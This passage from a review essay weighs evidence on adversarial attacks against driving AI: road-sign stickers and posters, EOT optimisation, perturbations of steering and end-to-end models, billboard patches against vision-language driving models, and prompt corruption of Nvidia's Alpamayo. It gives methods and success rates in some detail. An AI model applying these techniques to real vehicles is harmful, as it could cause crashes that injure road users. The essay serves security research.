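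Kurakin and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, testing the prints on a network they had not used to make them. They held the prints in front of a phone running the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source app that classifies what the camera sees. The app recognised the clean print of a washing machine and mislabelled the altered ones. They repeated the attack live at GeekPwn 2016, but they reported no success rate for it and ran no detailed experiments on transfer between networks.

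All of these prints were flat, and the phone was nearly straight in front of them. The software also used the QR codes to restore each image to its original position and size before the network classified it. A camera in a moving car does not have these aids, and researchers soon disagreed about how much that matters.

### The dispute over distance and angle

In July 2017 a group at the University of Illinois reported that a network correctly classified most of the pictures they took of an altered image from different distances and angles. They thought that the perturbation worked only at a particular scale, so a car would misread an altered stop sign over only a short stretch of its approach. Later that year, the same group's *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) described their difficulties in making a physical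 stop sign that would fool an object detector.

OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) appeared about a week after the July paper and challenged the idea that varied views would protect self-driving cars, but it acknowledged that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. In its example, Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002, or about 0.6 pixels on an image 299 pixels wide, undid the attack.

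The full answer came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the perturbation for many views at once. Let X be the original image, X′ the altered one and t a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in lighting. EOT looks for the X′ that maximises

E[ log p(target | t(X′)) ] − λ · E[ distance between t(X′) and t(X) ]

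where E is the average over all the transformations and λ sets how heavily a visible difference counts against the attack. They measured the distance in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equally large to people. Each step of the optimisation samples new transformations and averages their gradients. A detail that helps in one view and hurts in another largely cancels out of this average, so the method favours patterns that work in most views.

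They tested EOT on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. One test altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and simulated 1,000 views of each, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original. Another used computer renderings of ten objects, each with 20 targets. They also 3D-printed a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso", and photographed each 100 times while moving around it. The network had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The table shows how often, in per cent, the network gave each kind of label.

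| Altered images or object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, simulated views | 96.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rendered objects, simulated views | 83.4 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| 3D-printed turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| 3D-printed baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Changing viewpoints therefore do not reliably protect against adversarial examples. But Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbation generally had to be larger to work across a wider range of views. The average distance per pixel from the original was about a hundred times larger for their rendered objects than for their flat photographs. They describe many of their examples as truly imperceptible and others as noticeable.

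EOT also gives no guarantee outside the range of views the attacker chose. For the 3D objects, the longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest, whereas a stop sign becomes eight times wider in the image as a car approaches from 40 metres to 5. Lu and colleagues were right about the attacks available when they ran their tests, and they limited their claim with the word "currently" in the title. Athalye and colleagues showed that better attacks existed, but did not show that one would fool a camera on a moving car.

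### Altered road signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested perturbations on real, full-sized road signs. They optimised each perturbation over photographs of signs at various distances and angles and over simulated changes, and kept it within the surface of the sign. They also allowed for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They attacked two networks that they had trained themselves. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign, with an accuracy of 91 per cent on its test set. The other, trained on a German collection in which they had replaced the stop signs with US ones, had an accuracy of 95.7 per cent.

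In the stationary test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they mounted a phone in a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. The table gives the percentage of images to which the network assigned the attacker's chosen label, which was a speed limit for the stop signs.

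| Altered sign | Network | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, subtle full-size poster | US signs | 100 | 100 |
| Stop sign, stickers like abstract art | US signs | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stop sign, stickers like graffiti | US signs | 66.7 | not reported |
| Right-turn sign, poster with a faded arrow | US signs | 73.3 | not reported |
| Stop sign, stickers like abstract art | German signs | 80 | 87.5 |

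The US network recognised the unaltered stop sign in every frame of the drive-by test, so the alterations caused the errors. The attack also worked on Inception v3, which labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone from nine of ten positions.

These rates come from conditions that favoured the attack. Eykholt and colleagues knew everything about the networks, and they cropped the sign out of each frame by hand to match the images they had used for the attack. When they cropped the images partly at random, the art stickers produced the chosen label 70 per cent of the time on the US network and 60 per cent on the German one. The US network still gave some wrong label 90 per cent of the time and the German one 100 per cent, which would be dangerous at a junction.

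A car has to find the sign as well as classify it. Lu and colleagues found that these stop signs did not fool standard object detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended the method to YOLO, a fast detector. A new poster fooled YOLO in 72.5 per cent of outdoor video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5 per cent. The poster also fooled another detector, Faster R-CNN, in 85.9 per cent of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2 per cent outdoors, so indoor results may not hold on a street.

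In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) measured separately how much a perturbation's size and its optimisation over many views help it survive. They altered 1,000 small images of German traffic signs and simulated changes in perspective, brightness and size. Their deterioration rate is the share of the attack's success that these changes remove. They measured a perturbation's size as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

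| Method | Average size of perturbation | Deterioration rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimisation | 0.18 | 89.75 |
| Ordinary optimisation, larger changes | 30.45 | 52.26 |
| Optimisation over many views | 31.43 | 3.60 |

Making the perturbation much larger let many of the attacks survive the camera, and optimising over many views let nearly all the rest survive. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try optimising over many views without also enlarging the perturbation. They set a minimum size because very small perturbations can disappear in printing and filming.

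They also ran a drive-by test with 30-inch posters on a pole beside the road. A GoPro behind the windscreen filmed as the car approached from about 25 metres away at 16 kilometres per hour. Software looked for circles in every fifth frame, cropped them and passed them to a classifier. The classifier gave an altered traffic sign the attacker's label in 92.82 per cent of the frames in which the software found the sign. The equivalent figure was 52.50 per cent for an altered company logo and 96.51 per cent for a sign designed from scratch.

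When Sitawarin and colleagues classified the same videos with a second network, the altered traffic sign and the sign designed from scratch did slightly better than before, at 96.68 and 97.71 per cent. The logo failed in every frame. The two high rates overstate how well the attacks transfer on average, because the researchers drove past only signs that had done well in simulation. Across all their high-resolution traffic signs, 7.14 per cent of the digital attacks transferred to the second network. However, a real attacker could also choose signs this way, and would need only one that works.

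### Signs that look natural

More recent studies try to make the altered object look less suspicious. Ji and colleagues altered only a narrow band around the edge of the sign. The band covered less than 10 per cent of the image on average and left the number or symbol clear. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at angles of up to 15 degrees. The attack succeeded in 78.3 per cent of cases on the network they had used to create it and in 43.3 to 51.7 per cent on three others. The success rate fell with distance even over this short range, perhaps because the prints were much smaller than real signs.

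Their design shows how far even a stealthy attack has to go beyond imperceptible changes. They guided the colours of the band with a threshold of 12 on a standard colour-difference scale, on which they describe differences from 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable. They write that a stricter threshold would have lowered the success rate. They judged stealth with image-similarity formulas and left tests with human viewers for later.

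Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator, rather than altering real signs, to design pictures that might pass for street art or advertising but that a detector identifies as a particular traffic sign. They filmed 60-centimetre posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in different light. The detector identified the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of frames overall. For the fake stop sign, the rate was 85.4 per cent in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. For a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign, it stayed above 96 per cent throughout. They also tested the posters against production cars, which a later section covers.

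Ma and colleagues then showed images to 121 people. Only 21 per cent thought that the new designs contained a real sign of the intended type, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs. 41 per cent thought the new designs were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 and 14 per cent for images from two older attacks that change individual pixels. The new designs have no correctly classified original, so they are closer to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues than to adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

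Some attacks avoid this conflict between strength and visibility by exploiting differences between what people see and what cameras record. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes patterns of infrared light on a sign, one of which aims to turn a speed limit of 100 into 30. People cannot see this light, but the main test camera detected it because it had no infrared filter. Sitawarin and colleagues tried lenticular printing, which shows different pictures from different angles. In an indoor test 1.9 metres from the signs, cameras at two different heights recorded different traffic signs. The network correctly read the sign each camera recorded, so this attack does not require a weakness in the network.

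### Two meanings of "perturbation"

The evidence for the argument's first premise comes from perturbations fitted to a single digital photograph, which change each pixel value by at most a small amount, ε. The road-sign tests instead use posters or stickers, which Eykholt and colleagues call "visible, but inconspicuous" because they expect people to ignore graffiti. A black sticker on white lettering can change a pixel value by 200, more than twelve times the largest ε in the print experiment.

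The argument works only if both premises refer to the same kind of change. If the change has to be imperceptible, the ImageNet results strongly support the first premise, but the second holds mainly for an attacker who has broken into the vehicle's computer. The FGSM prints and the infrared patterns are exceptions, though the prints worked only under easy viewing conditions and whether the infrared patterns work depends on the camera. If the change only has to look harmless, the road-sign tests support the second premise fairly well, but the ImageNet results no longer establish the first, because a network's response to tiny changes across the whole image does not predict its response to a large change in one place.

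The first premise would have to rest on the sign tests instead, which is possible but gives it a narrower basis. Most of them used a few carefully chosen signs and networks that the researchers knew in full. "Harmless-looking" also needs its own evidence, at least for a sign that has to stay up for weeks. Ma and colleagues asked people about images, and nobody in these studies left an altered sign on a public road to see how long it would last.

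## Whether the networks in vehicles share the weakness

The argument's third premise is that the networks in vehicles share the weakness of image classifiers. This assumes that findings about networks that label pictures also hold for networks that steer or plan, an assumption researchers have tested many times. It also assumes that findings about networks anyone can download hold for the ones carmakers install, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

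The weakness extends beyond classification. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, trajectory prediction, lane segmentation, mapping and the interpretation of lidar data.

### What the attacker aims at

The basic iterative method doesn't depend on labels, because it works with any loss that has an input gradient. When the output changes, the attacker writes a new loss and needs a new definition of success:

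- **A label.** The attack succeeds if the network gives a wrong label, or the chosen one.
- **A box around an object.** The attacker may want the detector to miss an object or to report one that isn't there. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how far a patch lowers a detector's average precision, which depends on both the boxes and their labels. Its patches also worked on detectors other than the one used to make them.
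- **A steering angle.** The output is a single number, and the attacker tries to push it far enough to one side.
- **A planned path.** The output is a list of future positions, and the attacker wants them to leave the lane or meet an obstacle.
- **A written explanation with a path.** The attacker can try to change either the text or the path.

Steering angles and paths vary continuously, unlike labels, which are either right or wrong. Almost any change to the image shifts the angle or path a little, so researchers have to decide how large a deviation counts as a successful attack, and a lower threshold gives a higher success rate.

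Results also depend on the kind of test. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests on recorded drives from closed-loop tests. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each mistake changes what the camera sees next.

### Steering networks in 2020

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked three networks that turn a single camera image into a steering angle. The networks were Nvidia's DAVE-2, one called Epoch that had done well in a public contest, and a version of the classifier VGG16 with a new final part. The angle ran from −1 to 1, and an attack counted as a success if it changed the angle by more than 0.3, enough to send the car clearly the wrong way.

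If f(X) is the steering angle for the original image and Δ is the change the attacker wants, a suitable loss for an altered image X′ is

L(X′) = (f(X′) − f(X) − Δ)²

Lowering this loss in small signed steps gives a targeted attack much like the one on labels. Deng and colleagues tested such an iterated sign method with full knowledge of each network. The attack succeeded on 59.2 per cent of images for Epoch, 31.8 per cent for DAVE-2 and 16.2 per cent for VGG16. Four other white-box attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every network.

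Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the sign method's cruder use of the gradient, but the attacks also had different limits on how much they could change each pixel value. The sign method's limit was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 3 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 13 if the limit applied to each of the five steps separately. One of the stronger attacks could change a pixel value by 0.3, or about 76. The low rates for the sign method, the closest to the basic iterative method, may therefore partly reflect its smaller limit.

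Perturbations made for one steering network rarely worked on another. The average success rate was about 4 per cent, though one pairing reached 30 per cent. Deng and colleagues note that this contradicts the findings on classifiers and suggest that steering networks may fit the same data in different ways. The success threshold may also have lowered the rates, because a transferred perturbation that moved the steering by 0.2 counted as a failure.

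All of these attacks were digital, and Deng and colleagues assumed that malware in the car would alter the images before they reached the network. The three networks processed one frame at a time and had 6 million to 68 million parameters, while some driving models that researchers attack today have more than 7 billion.

### Attacks on end-to-end models

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked two newer models. TransFuser combines camera images with lidar data and plans a path. SimLingo feeds camera images through a vision network into a language model, which produces the driving actions. Both contain transformers, networks that weigh how each part of the input relates to the others.

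Adversarial Flow Matching doesn't add a perturbation to the pixels directly. It uses an image generator:

1. Compress the camera image into a shorter list of numbers, and trace this list back to the noise from which the generator would produce it.
2. Make small changes to the noise and to the direction in which the generator moves it.
3. Turn the result back into a picture.
4. Compare what the driving model's transformer computes from the new picture and from the original. Adjust the changes to widen the difference, with extra weight on the road and on the areas that matter most to the transformer.
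5. Repeat from step 2, for 50 rounds in all.

The limits apply to the generator's internal numbers, so this attack has no ε for pixel values. Zeng and colleagues call the attack imperceptible based on image-similarity formulas, without testing it on human viewers. They also call it grey-box because the attacker needs gradients from the transformer but not from the rest of the model, though that is still far more access than an outsider normally has.

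They first tested it on recorded drives from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An attack succeeded if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Attack | TransFuser, highway | TransFuser, busy junctions | SimLingo, day | SimLingo, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| PGD | 92.0 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
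| Adversarial Flow Matching | 88.2 | 69.4 | 87.1 | 86.0 |

Of these three attacks, PGD, a close relative of the basic iterative method, succeeded most often in every setting. It visibly altered the images, however, so these rates don't show how often it would succeed with changes people wouldn't notice. The TransFuser results also suggest that adding other sensors may not protect a car. The attack altered only the camera images, not the lidar data, yet the planned path still failed in most cases.

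In the closed-loop test, SimLingo drove ten simulated routes while the attack altered one frame in every ten. The figures are averages over the routes.

| Attack | Route completed (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Collisions | Routes where the car got stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 42.3 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 70 |
| PGD | 23.1 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 70 |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 17.3 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 60 |

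Adversarial Flow Matching took the car off the road more often, while the two older attacks caused more collisions. The test used only ten routes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the difference between the attacked and unattacked car is not.

Each altered picture took about 6.7 seconds to compute on a powerful graphics card. A simulator can pause while this happens, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 93 metres in that time, so the picture no longer matches the camera's view. Zeng and colleagues suggest altering only a few critical frames or printing the patterns, but report no test with printed patterns.

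An attacker can avoid the delay by computing a universal perturbation beforehand. *UniAda* (2026) presents a white-box attack of this kind, which disturbs steering and acceleration simultaneously with a change meant to be invisible. On three end-to-end models, it caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those from the closest competing attack.

*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that generate candidate paths and score them. Its perturbations led to collisions in 63.3 per cent of cases for the planner DiffusionDrive and 48.7 per cent for GTRS-Dense. Repeating small steps made the attack more effective, as it does against classifiers. In one series of tests, the collision rate rose from 31.7 per cent after 5 PGD steps to 60.8 per cent after 50.

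### Patches beside the road

An attacker who can't get into the car's computer has to put something in view of its cameras. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) simulated this in CARLA with three vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which describe the scene in words and recommend an action.

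In one scenario, the car drove at 30 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend accelerating. The patch filled a one-square-metre advertisement on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove at 85 kilometres per hour beside a concrete barrier, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend turning right, into the barrier. The patch was on a billboard measuring two metres by one.

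The attack was black-box, so it estimated the gradient from the models' answers. In each round, it drew 20 random patterns and showed the model the current patch with each pattern added and then subtracted. It compared the answers with a target sentence, such as "The driver should accelerate and continue forward because the road is clear", and moved the patch towards the patterns that brought the answers closer to it. Over 150 rounds, each patch took about 6,000 queries.

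With a patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without one. The errors lasted three to four seconds on average, so a filter that ignores brief mistakes would not have removed them. At the crossing, the patch cut the share of frames in which Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian from 92.3 to 21.2 per cent. LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 per cent of frames but gave the unsafe advice in 68.4 per cent, so it must have done both in at least 16.6 per cent.

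Fernandez and colleagues describe the experiments as closed-loop, but their success rates count unsafe advice, not crashes. They leave physical tests to future work.

The same group studied transfer in an earlier paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). They made a patch for each of the three models and tried it on the other two. The table gives success rates in per cent for the pedestrian crossing.

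| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

On the highway, transferred patches succeeded 61.7 to 74.3 per cent of the time, far above the 4 per cent that Deng and colleagues measured. Transfer matters because an attacker beside the road is unlikely to know which model a passing car uses.

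The comparison runs had no patch, so they can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of any garish billboard. If garish billboards confuse all three models, that would look like transfer. Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to the similar vision networks of Dolphins and LeapVAD, but in both scenarios, patches transferred better between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, in both directions, than between LeapVAD and Dolphins.

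Transfer was weaker and less even in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. Images made against SimLingo misled TransFuser in 12.8 per cent of cases. Images made against TransFuser misled SimLingo in 46.7 per cent, but all six attacks they compared scored between 45 and 51 per cent in that direction. One of the six, which shifts colours, scored at most 32 per cent when aimed at SimLingo directly. Because the rate hardly depends on the attack, it may reflect how SimLingo handles TransFuser's images more than it reflects transfer. These results don't support the claim by Zeng and colleagues that an attacker only has to know that the target contains a transformer.

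### Attacks across video frames

Many newer models interpret a series of frames, so an error in one frame may not last. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack meant to disrupt the links between frames. It first alters the objects in the frames that best match a description of the video, then alters the moving regions so that a substitute model no longer represents neighbouring frames as similar. The attack is digital, and it works on the target models only if changes made using the substitute also fool them.

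On two collections of recorded driving videos, the full attack succeeded against two general-purpose models in 71 to 96.5 per cent of cases. Dolphins, the only driving model tested, was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 46.2 and 47.1 per cent. On the larger collection, adding the stage that targets the links between frames didn't help against Dolphins, since the first stage alone had succeeded in 46.9 per cent of cases.

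The attack counted as successful whenever the model's descriptions before and after it shared less than half their words. A harmless rewording could meet that test, and no model in the experiment controlled a vehicle. The first stage used a budget of 32, the same one Elsayed and colleagues chose for their 2018 experiment so that people could notice the change, though Bin Jahlan and colleagues call their own changes imperceptible.

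### ReasonBreak and the Alpamayo models

Alpamayo is a family of driving models from Nvidia. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a language model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation that links each driving decision to its causes. A second network then uses the language model's internal activity to turn random noise into a path for the car.

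In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 through the prompt and left the images unchanged. They scrambled words, changed capitalization and added typing errors, but kept the meaning. The attack was black-box. In the closed-loop test, it applied a new random corruption each time the simulator called the model, without searching for effective ones.

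Across 50 simulated drives, attacks on the path succeeded in 72.0 per cent of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 48.0 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Success meant that the car strayed at least half a metre further from the reference path than in a clean run, for at least four steps in a row. With stricter thresholds, the rates fall:

| Extra deviation | Alpamayo 1 (%) | Alpamayo 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72 | 48 |
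| 1 m | 58 | 34 |
| 2 m | 44 | 26 |
| 3 m | 32 | 20 |

Half a metre may be harmless on a wide road, while three metres is about the width of a lane. Chance probably accounts for some of the successes, because two clean runs in the simulator can also differ. For Alpamayo 1, successful attacks added about three or four collisions.

The attacks also changed the explanations, but these changes were only weakly related to changes in the car's path. The car could swerve while the explanation stayed much the same, so a passenger or engineer can't rely on the explanation to reveal an attack. Harmless instructions full of typing errors affected the models more than clearly written malicious instructions, which had little effect on either model.

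ReasonBreak altered text, not pictures, so it is not evidence that an altered picture would mislead Alpamayo. It also requires a way to change the text. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the default prompt is a fixed instruction that begins "You are a driving assistant". Nobody can change that prompt from the roadside. Teymoorianfard and colleagues consider cars that take spoken or typed commands, where noise and transcription errors could corrupt the text. Still, the result shows that a large, recent model from a major supplier can respond badly to small changes in its input.

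### From research models to cars on the road

The networks in deployed cars probably share this weakness, because carmakers and researchers both train large networks with gradients, often from similar components. Every driving model in these studies failed under some attack. The weakness has persisted from classifiers with a few layers to models with billions of parameters, so it would be surprising if commercial training happened to remove it.

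Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that people install in ordinary cars, also appears vulnerable. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that patch attacks caused accidents in every simulation when no additional safety mechanisms were active. Openpilot also crashed in one scenario without any attack, when the car ahead braked suddenly on a curve.

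These studies don't show how easily an outsider could exploit the weakness in a particular car. The high success rates for subtle changes come from digital attacks, mostly with access to the model's gradients. The roadside attacks used patches that anyone could see. None of the studies combined an unnoticeable change with a real camera and an unknown model.

Several cameras would also make a roadside attack harder. The Clemson tests by Fernandez and colleagues used one forward-facing camera. Alpamayo 1.5 takes images from four cameras and Alpamayo 2 from six, according to *ReactBench-AD* (2026). Two of them face forward, one with a wide view and one with a telephoto lens, so a patch ahead of the car would appear at two sizes. Lidar and radar can help too, depending on how the car uses them. TransFuser mixed lidar data into the same network that the attack disrupted, whereas a separate system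 that brakes for any solid object would not depend on that network.

Nvidia has disclosed much about Alpamayo, including its design, its cameras and the amount of driving it was trained on (about 80,000 hours for version 1.5 and 115,000 for version 2). Teymoorianfard and colleagues knew of no other public driving model from industry that offered explanations, paths and comparable support for testing. Manufacturers typically don't reveal which model a vehicle runs, as Fernandez and colleagues point out in their transfer study.

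Without the model, outsiders can't measure its accuracy under PGD. They also can't easily test 6,000 patches, as the black-box attack in CARLA did, if each trial means driving past a billboard. They can buy a car and watch how it reacts to an altered sign, as a later section describes. But if the car drives on correctly, they can't tell whether the network resisted the attack, the camera blurred the pattern or another sensor corrected the mistake. The next software update may also replace the network they tested.

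## When a wrong label becomes a wrong manoeuvre

The argument's fourth premise is that the network's error changes how the vehicle drives. Testing it requires two measures. Component-level success is how often an attack makes one network fail, and researchers usually count it per video frame. A system-level effect is a change in what the whole vehicle does, such as running a stop sign or braking unnecessarily. The second measure includes timing. *RACF* (2026) counts late braking in its stop-sign trials as a failure, even though the car eventually responded to the sign.

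### Between the label and the brakes

In a car with separate stages for detection, tracking and planning, a missed detection affects the tracker first. The tracker starts to follow an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses, commonly between 5 and 40. If an attack hides a sign in half of all frames, at random, the chance that it hides the sign in any given six consecutive frames is 1.6 per cent. For forty frames, the chance is practically zero.

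Braking distance then sets a deadline. A car travelling at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is 15 metres. If the car learns of the stop sign when it is closer than that, it can't stop at the line. If it learns of the sign earlier, it can. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign therefore has to keep the sign from the tracker until the car is within 15 metres, and hiding it after that adds nothing.

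In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 121 papers on sensor attacks to trace how errors pass from stage to stage. They treat an attack as intermittent if it succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames. If the car combines several sensors, the false reading also has to outweigh the correct ones, and some errors matter only in certain scenes.

Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants a false car in the lidar data. A false car directly ahead would trigger hard braking, but current equipment can hardly place one that close. A false car farther away that seems to be moving is easier to create, and the prediction stage may extend its path until it crosses the victim's. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a related effect. A fixed pattern on a real vehicle makes the detector misjudge the vehicle's position, and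 the attack needs the tracker to turn these errors into a path that shifts over time. The car behind then brakes because the vehicle seems to be cutting in.

These rules assume separate stages. Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end systems, where simulated attacks have changed the driving directly.

### Filmed stop signs and a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that earlier researchers had judged attacks that hide objects from detectors only by the share of frames in which the detector failed. They took three such attacks on stop signs, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, and measured what a whole car would do. RP2 is the sticker attack on YOLO from the University of Michigan and its partners. Their experiment combined real video with a simulator:

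1. They printed the altered signs at full size and put them beside a real road.
2. They filmed each sign with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, in nine distance bands, and measured how often the detector found it in each band. Every rate comes from at least 400 frames.
3. In a driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign. Software deleted detections of the sign at random, at the rate measured for that distance.
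4. A tracker, a planner from the self-driving software Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from Openpilot drove the car using the detections that remained.
5. If the car crossed the stop line, the run counted as a violation.

The test was run ten times at each of three speeds typical of American roads with stop signs: 25, 30 and 35 mph. Across five pairings of attack and detector, component-level success rates ranged from 5.2 to 71.2 per cent. At speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks caused a violation.

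At 30 mph, for example, the car's braking distance is about 15 metres, so the last distance band before it must brake is 15 to 20 metres. In that band, YOLO v3 detected the unaltered sign in every frame and the sign with the SIB attack in 90.4 per cent of frames. A tracker that tolerates five misses would lose the sign only if the detector missed it six times in a row. At a miss rate of 9.6 per cent, the chance of that in any given six frames is less than one in a million. The attack was much more effective between 20 and 25 metres, where it cut detection from 80.1 to 38.2 per cent, but at that distance the car still had time to detect the sign.

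The highest component-level figure, 71.2 per cent, is also less impressive than it looks because it comes from using RP2 against YOLO v2, an older detector that has trouble detecting distant signs. The table shows the percentage of frames in which YOLO v2 detected each sign.

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Sign with RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 |
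| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20–25 m | 0 | 0.1 |
| 25–45 m | 0 | 0 |

The 71.2 per cent is the average miss rate over the nine bands. In five of them, the detector never found the unaltered sign either. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4 per cent, so the attack added about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

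The absence of violations depends partly on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. With hard braking, the original attack still caused no violations. With gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows from about 20 to 36 metres, and FTE hides the sign in at least 96 per cent of frames beyond 30 metres. The car ran the sign in 20 per cent of runs under one tracker setting and 50 per cent under another. The average over all six combinations was 18 per cent. A real car that normally brakes gently could presumably brake harder when it detects a sign late, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

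### Attacks designed around the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take the approach into account. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a size of

s = L · f / D

where f is the camera's focal length. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s², so the sign is small in most of them. Earlier attacks had given every size equal weight. The new versions used the realistic distribution and concentrated on the critical range, which runs from the distance at which the detector first sees the sign to the braking distance.

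The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign. It leaves out speeds at which the car also failed to stop reliably for the unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
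| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 | 0 | 100 |

On average, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. Component-level success averaged over all distances rose much less, for example from 71.2 to 87.8 per cent for RP2. Within the critical range, which matters more for violations, RP2's success rose from 33.1 to 84.6 per cent. The realistic sizes alone raised violations to only 20 per cent, and the critical range alone raised them to only 28 per cent.

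The attack was less effective against slower cars. At 25 mph the braking distance is about 10 metres, so the attack has to keep working until the sign is large in the image. Between 10 and 15 metres, the redesigned FTE hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4.3 per cent of frames. The car failed to stop in one run out of ten, and only after Wang and colleagues had further adjusted the pattern.

Stop signs may also be a harder target than other objects. Wang and colleagues tested an older attack, which uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian, by digitally adding the pattern to real videos. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47 per cent of runs even without the redesign, and in 82 per cent with it. They give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions may be due to the detector's own weakness. Steering can be vulnerable too. *Experimental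 Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane before a driver could react.

The experiment shows that the per-frame rates in the original papers were poor evidence of danger. It also shows that an attacker who knows the detector and plans for the braking distance can do far better than the original attacks, so it isn't evidence that cars are safe from hidden stop signs. Wang and colleagues had full knowledge of the detectors and never tested a real car.

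### Four production cars on a car park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same three attacks transfer to four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't reveal which car is which, but the four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

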